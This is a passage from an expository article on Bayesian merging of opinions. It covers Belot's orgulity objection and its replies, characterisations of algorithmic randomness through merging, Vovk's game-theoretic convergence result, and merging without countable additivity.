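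They also show that an agent who keeps updating ends up in such an equilibrium if its behaviour and belief settle down and it is impatient enough. For a patient agent, they add the condition that the agent sees nothing left to learn. This condition is needed because the value of experimenting can be negative when actions affect future circumstances as well as beliefs, although it is never negative when beliefs are the only link between periods.

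Some equilibria persist only because the agent never experiments. Esponda and Pouzo therefore define a stricter version of equilibrium that is robust to small amounts of experimentation. This rules out the failure in the two-armed example, because even rare accidental pulls would eventually reveal that the second arm is good. The stricter definition doesn't help the cautious agent with the projects. If that agent is bold 1% of the time, its estimate of the success rate rises only from 0.400 to 0.403, and it remains cautious.

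## Does merging show that Bayesian belief is objective?

Bayes' rule determines how an agent should respond to data, but it leaves the choice of prior almost entirely open. If two scientists report different posterior probabilities because they chose different priors, it is unclear why anyone else should trust either number. Many Bayesians reply that priors "wash out", meaning that the scientists' probabilities converge as they collect and share data, so their choice of prior stops mattering.

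Nielsen and Stewart quote Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who in 1963 called merging "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". In 1877 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had asked for a method of inquiry that would lead everyone to the same final conclusion, and Huttegger thinks Bayesian updating comes close. Huttegger and colleagues more cautiously suggest that agreement between people is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity, and that merging guarantees this agreement if the priors are close enough in a precise sense.

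The argument doesn't require a uniquely correct prior, and the priors can be very far apart. Suppose one scientist is 99% sure that a coin is fair and gives the other 1% to a bias of 0.6, while a colleague reverses these probabilities. Their forecasts of the entire future start at a total variation distance of 0.98. After 450 tosses, half of them heads, the distance is 0.01, and the colleague has come to agree that the coin is nearly certain to be fair. If 60% of the tosses land heads instead, the first scientist is the one who changes their mind, and the two agree about as quickly that the coin is biased.

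### Certainty about one's own success

Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that the convergence theorems don't show that a rational Bayesian will find the truth. They show only that the Bayesian is certain of finding it. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty is a flaw in the Bayesian account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Suppose an agent watches a coin and wants to know whether tails will eventually stop. No finite history settles this. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a coin that is fair forever. It divides the other half among coins that are fair for the first $N$ tosses and land heads ever after, with probability 1/4 for $N=0$, 1/8 for $N=1$, and so on. If the last tail came on toss $m$ and $k$ heads have followed it, the odds that tails will eventually stop are

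$$\tfrac23\, 2^{\,k-m} + \tfrac13\, 2^{-(m+k)}.$$

The second term is tiny after the first few tosses. So once a tail has appeared, if the current run of heads is longer than everything before it, the agent thinks tails will probably stop, and otherwise it doesn't.

Now suppose the coin lands tails once, heads twice, tails once, heads five times, tails once, heads eleven times, and so on, with each run of heads one toss longer than the whole sequence before it. The agent's probability that tails will stop rises to about 0.57 by the end of each run of heads, then falls with the next tail, to 0.06 on toss 4 and 0.001 on toss 10. The probability rises and falls like this forever, although tails never stop.

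Belot proves that this happens to every agent who is open-minded about such a question, in the sense that no finite history permanently settles whether the agent's probability for it is above or below 1/2. The sequences on which the agent fails are also topologically typical, meaning that the others form a meagre set. Meagre sets can be described by a game in which two players take turns extending a history by any finite block of tosses. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the resulting infinite sequence out of it. Here the second player can always add a run of heads longer than the whole history so far, followed by a tail.

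The agent nevertheless gives these sequences probability zero. With a fair coin, the chance that any tail on toss 20 or later is followed by a run of heads longer than everything before the run is below one in a million. In Freedman's result on typical inconsistency, too, the agent gives probability zero to a topologically large set.

Belot accepts that the problem is hard for everyone. Any rule that answers yes or no after each toss, and whose answer later tosses could always change, also fails on typical sequences. But someone who uses such a rule can admit that it might fail, while a Bayesian has to assign probability zero to failure. Changing the prior to give positive probability to some of the sequences where it fails doesn't help, because the new prior will fail on infinitely many others and give those probability zero too.

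Belot argues that the troublesome sequences are ordinary hypotheses, which a Bayesian can't dismiss as sceptical fantasies like the hypothesis that life is a dream, because observation eventually rules out every false sequence. He also thinks that rationality permits open-mindedness. His example is an astronomer who suspects that the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion is chaotic but thinks it might be periodic. It would be strange to require that some finite record could settle the question for this astronomer, whatever later observations showed.

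### Modesty and its price

Nielsen and Stewart say in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues read Belot as forbidding agents to give probability 1 to a meagre set. That rule would be far too strict. It would make it irrational to be certain that a coin is fair, because the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 form a meagre set. In a typical sequence, the frequency of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, which few people would expect of a real coin. The frequency keeps swinging because the second player can keep adding enormous runs of heads and then of tails.

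Nielsen and Stewart think Belot needs only a weaker premise, that modesty is sometimes *permissible*. They compare his argument with de Finetti's argument about a lottery with a ticket for every whole number. De Finetti thought a rational person should be free to consider this lottery fair. Countable additivity rules this out, because equal probabilities for infinitely many tickets add up either to zero or to infinity. With finite additivity, each ticket can have probability zero of winning while the probability that some ticket wins is one.

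Adam Elga also dropped countable additivity in his 2016 reply to Belot. Without it, an agent can give positive probability to a typical set of sequences on which the agent fails to converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart show that such agents can still make ordinary forecasts. For every agent, they construct another that gives the same probability to each finite history but probability 1 to every typical event.

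For example, suppose someone averages the prior about tails stopping with its twin's. Data can't shift the weights of 1/2, because the two priors agree on the probability of every history. The twin gives probability zero to tails stopping, so the average gives it half the probability that the original agent does. On the troublesome sequences, this average swings between about 0.29 and nearly zero. This person gives probability 1/2 to never settling the question, which is the kind of modesty Belot wanted to allow.

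*Deceptive Credences* (2020) answers Elga, and Nielsen and Stewart, by studying agents whose probabilities approach certainty in a falsehood. De Finetti's lottery shows how this can happen. Suppose a person gives probability 1/2 to the lottery being fair and 1/2 to its favouring low numbers, with probability 1/2 for ticket 1, 1/4 for ticket 2, and so on. Whichever ticket wins, its probability was zero if the lottery was fair and positive if it was not. The person therefore becomes certain that the lottery was unfair. They can foresee this before the draw, so they give probability 1/2 to becoming certain of something false.

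Huttegger notes in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) that agents who represent their uncertainty with a set of probability measures instead of a single one also avoid Belot's conclusion. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Huttegger argues that the worry largely disappears for large but finite numbers of observations. In the sequence above, the agent's probability for the false answer exceeds 1/2 only eighteen times in the first million tosses. But this reply doesn't cover every case. If each run of heads were ten times as long as everything before it, the agent would favour the false answer on about nine tosses in ten.

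The topological part of Belot's argument seems the weakest. Nielsen and Stewart say it needs an account of when confidence should follow typicality, and the example of the fair coin suggests that it often shouldn't. But Glymour's point doesn't depend on topology. The narrow agent was certain it would merge with the broad agent, and it was wrong for any coin with a bias above 1/2.

### On which sequences do agents merge?

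The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees merging outside some set of probability zero, but it doesn't specify which sequences are in that set. The theory of algorithmic randomness is more specific about this for computable measures.

Let $Q$ be a computable measure on sequences of tosses that gives every finite history positive probability. A *Martin-Löf test* is a computable list of events $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ such that $Q(U_n) \le 2^{-n}$ and a program can confirm that a sequence belongs to $U_n$, whenever it does, from finitely many of its tosses. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every $U_n$, and it is *Martin-Löf random* for $Q$ if it fails no test. *Schnorr randomness* is defined in the same way, but uses only the tests for which a program can also calculate the probabilities $Q(U_n)$ to any accuracy. Since these are all Martin-Löf tests, every Martin-Löf random sequence is also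 Schnorr random.

For a fair coin, let $U_n$ be the event that the first $n$ tosses land heads. These events form a test that an endless run of heads fails. The binary digits of $\pi$ fail a similar test, because a computer can calculate them.

Huttegger and colleagues characterize both kinds of randomness by merging. Let $P$ be another computable measure that gives every finite history positive probability, and write $D_n$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$'s forecast of the next toss after $n$ tosses to $P$'s. They consider $P$ close enough to $Q$ if the expected log ratio

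$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln\frac{Q(x^n)}{P(x^n)}\right]$$

stays below some finite bound for all $n$. This implies that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. For the sceptic and the optimist, the smallest such bound is about 18.2.

> **Theorem (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando).** A sequence is Martin-Löf random for $Q$ if and only if $\sum_n D_n$ is finite on that sequence for every $P$ that is close enough to $Q$. It is Schnorr random if and only if the sum is finite on that sequence for every such $P$ whose smallest bound is also computable.

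If the sum is finite, $D_n$ goes to zero, so the next-toss forecasts converge.

Let $P$ be the measure of Dev, who gives probability one half to a coin being fair and one half to its having two heads, and let $Q$ be the measure of someone certain that the coin is fair. Dev abandons the two-headed hypothesis at the first tail, and from then on Dev's forecasts match those of $Q$. If every toss lands heads, Dev's forecast of heads approaches 1 while the forecast under $Q$ stays at 1/2, so $D_n$ grows without limit. This is the only sequence on which the two fail to merge, and it isn't random for a fair coin.

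The theorem can be proved using the log ratio $L_n = \ln\big(Q(x^n)/P(x^n)\big)$, which tends to rise under $Q$. If $Q$ forecasts heads with probability 0.5 and $P$ with 0.6, a head lowers the log ratio by 0.182 and a tail raises it by 0.223, so under $Q$ it rises by 0.020 on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. A theorem of Doob's splits $L_n$ into the sum of these predictable rises, $\sum_n D_n$, and a martingale made up of the deviations from them. The martingale has mean zero, so the expected value of the sum is at most the bound on the expected log ratio.

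So $\sum_n D_n$ has a finite expected value, and a program can approximate it from below by adding up more and more terms. Leonid Levin had shown that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when every non-negative quantity with these two properties is finite on it. So the sum is finite on every Martin-Löf random sequence, which proves one direction. To prove the other, Huttegger and colleagues start from any such quantity and construct a measure $P$ whose divergences from $Q$ add up to it. At each history they choose $P$'s next forecast by solving two equations, one that makes the predictable rise equal to the required amount and one that makes $P$'s probabilities add up correctly. If the quantity is infinite on some sequence, $P$ doesn't merge with $Q$ there in the required sense. The proof for Schnorr randomness is the same, except that the expected value must be computable.

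The theorem makes "almost surely" precise. An agent is guaranteed to agree with everyone sufficiently close on exactly those sequences that obey every statistical law a computer could check against the agent's own measure. But which sequences count as random in this sense still depends on that measure. A coin of bias exactly 0.65 almost surely produces a sequence that isn't random for the sceptic. The sceptic assigns a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to the frequency being within 0.01 of 0.65 after a million tosses, and about 1 in 100,000 to its being within 0.001 after a billion. The coin's frequency almost surely falls within all but finitely many of these narrowing ranges, and the ranges can be combined into a test that the sequence fails under the sceptic's measure.

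### Betting against two forecasters

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, removes the agent's measure from the conclusion altogether. Two forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future before each observation. A gambler starts with one dollar to bet against each of them, at the odds they announce, and can never lose more than that. For simplicity, assume that the forecasters always give every finite continuation positive probability. Vovk proves that the gambler has a strategy that guarantees at least one of three outcomes on *every* sequence:

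- the total variation distance between the two forecasts goes to zero,
- the gambler's capital against the first forecaster grows without limit, or
- the gambler's capital against the second forecaster grows without limit.

If the gambler becomes infinitely rich at a forecaster's expense, the forecaster is discredited. So either the forecasts converge or the data discredit someone.

Suppose the first forecaster gives heads probability 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8. The gambler can place these bets:

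| Result of the toss | Capital against the first | Capital against the second | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | × 4/3 | × 5/6 | × 10/9 |
| Tails | × 2/3 | × 5/3 | × 10/9 |

Each forecaster considers the bet fair. For the first, the average factor is $0.5 \times 4/3 + 0.5 \times 2/3 = 1$, and for the second it is $0.8 \times 5/6 + 0.2 \times 5/3 = 1$. But the product of the gambler's two capitals grows by a ninth whichever way the coin lands. After a hundred such tosses the product is about 37,600, so at least one of the capitals has grown by a factor of at least 194.

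In general, the bets multiply the product by $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho = \int\sqrt{fg}$ is the overlap used to define the Hellinger distance. Vovk's proof uses the fact that if two forecasts of the entire future have an overlap below some level, their overlap on a long enough finite stretch is also below it. The gambler bets on that stretch, waits for it to end and looks for the next disagreement. If large disagreements never stop, the product grows without limit.

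This result doesn't require absolute continuity. The forecasters don't have to use Bayes' rule, or even base their successive forecasts on a single probability measure. The result also covers forecasters who are certain of different biases, to whom the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply. But it doesn't guarantee that either forecaster is right. If both are certain of a bias of 0.30 and the true bias is 0.75, a gambler who bets on heads gets rich against both.

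Vovk regards it as a serious weakness that the theorem describes only the limit. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) gives exact figures for forecasts of the next observation. If neither of the gambler's capitals ever exceeds \$100, their product never exceeds 10,000, so the forecasts 0.5 and 0.8 can occur together at most 87 times, however the coin lands.

### Merging without countable additivity

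The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected and Savage's axioms don't require. Anyone who defends subjective probability with Savage's axioms therefore needs a further assumption to appeal to the theorem. Pomatto and colleagues determine how much of the result holds without countable additivity. They say that an agent has the *Blackwell–Dubins property* if its forecasts merge with those of every agent whose measure is absolutely continuous with respect to its own.

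They prove that, for coin tosses, an agent has this property exactly when its measure is *not* an average of two different measures that agree on every finite history. The agent from earlier who never learns whether a fair coin will one day start landing only heads has a measure that is such an average. If an agent's measure isn't such an average, then for every event, however complicated, there is an event that a finite number of tosses can decide such that the agent is almost certain that both events happen or neither does. This reduces the problem to finite histories.

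Countable additivity is therefore sufficient for the property but not necessary. For example, some agents give every finite history the same probability as a fair coin would, are certain that tails will eventually stop, and still have the property.

Someone who cares only about events that finitely many tosses can decide also loses little by giving up countable additivity. On these events, any finitely additive measure agrees with some countably additive one. Therefore, if one agent's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to another's, the largest gap between their probabilities for these events still goes to zero in probability.

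However, the property conflicts with the modesty that Elga's reply was meant to allow. Suppose a second agent has the first agent's measure conditioned on some event $A$. The second agent is certain of $A$, and its measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the first agent's. If the first agent has the property, its probability for $A$ must therefore approach 1 whenever $A$ is true, at least in the sense that exceptions become improbable under its own measure. By the same argument, its probability for $A$ must approach 0 whenever $A$ is false. The person who averaged a prior with its twin's gives probability 1/2 to never settling whether tails will stop, but doesn't merge with the original agent. They disagree forever about whether the sequence is one of the troublesome ones, to which the original agent gives probability zero.

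Pomatto and colleagues connect the property with the practical problem of exposing a fake expert. Bob claims to know the probabilities of future events and announces a probability measure. Alice has already chosen a test that specifies, for each measure, the finite histories that would lead her to reject it. To be fair to honest experts, the test must have only a small probability, say at most 0.05, of rejecting the announced measure if that measure is correct. Even if Bob knows nothing, he can choose his measure at random to improve his chances of passing.

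If Alice accepts only measures with the Blackwell–Dubins property, a simple test works. She picks one sequence, such as endless heads, and rejects a measure once the tosses so far match this sequence and the measure gave them a probability below 0.05. For example, she rejects the fair-coin measure after five heads in a row, which have probability 1/32 under that measure. No matter how Bob randomizes over finitely many measures, he fails the test if the run of heads is long enough.

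If Alice has to accept every finitely additive measure that satisfies Savage's axioms, no test works. One such measure describes a person who is certain that a tail will come, but also that it will come later than any date one can name. This measure gives probability 1 to every finite run of heads, so a test that is fair to honest experts can't reject it on an endless run of heads. There is a similar measure for every other sequence. Bob doesn't know which sequence will occur, but Pomatto and colleagues use a minimax theorem from game theory to show that he can randomize to pass with probability close to 0.95 on every sequence.

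So the opinions that data can bring together are also the ones that allow Alice to expose a fake. This holds only when experts may lie, because she can test any single, honestly reported opinion by waiting for an event to which it gives a low probability.

### Too late, and too much in common

Even if merging is certain, it may come too late to matter. The sceptic and the optimist need hundreds of thousands of tosses to agree closely about the entire future, and other agents may need far more. Nielsen and Stewart point out that real disputes always involve finite evidence, and finite evidence can drive rational people further apart. A lasting disagreement about vaccines or climate policy therefore doesn't prove that someone is irrational.

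How serious this is depends on the question. People usually want to agree about a few hypotheses or the near future, which takes much less data than agreeing about every event at once. The two scientists with rival hypotheses about a coin needed only 450 tosses, and Vovk's limit of 87 disagreements applies from the first toss.

A harder objection to answer is that absolute continuity presupposes much of the agreement that merging is supposed to explain. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that a scientific community consists, in part, of people who rule out the same things. Any account of scientific inference would then be relative to a community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this idea makes scientists satisfy absolute continuity by definition, when the question was whether real research communities satisfy it. Huttegger and colleagues accept that their own conditions are substantive,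 because those conditions require agents to share some basic assumptions about the process that produces the data.

Evidence can't overturn an assumption that everyone is certain of. The sceptic and the optimist disagree about the coin's bias, but both are certain that the tosses are independent given the bias. Suppose the coin actually repeats its last result with probability 0.9. Heads then make up half the tosses in the long run, and both agents come to forecast heads with probability close to 0.5. Their forecasts almost agree, but each is off by about 0.4. Someone who thought the coin was probably fair, but gave a 1% chance to its repeating itself in this way, would typically be more than 90% sure after twenty tosses that it does.
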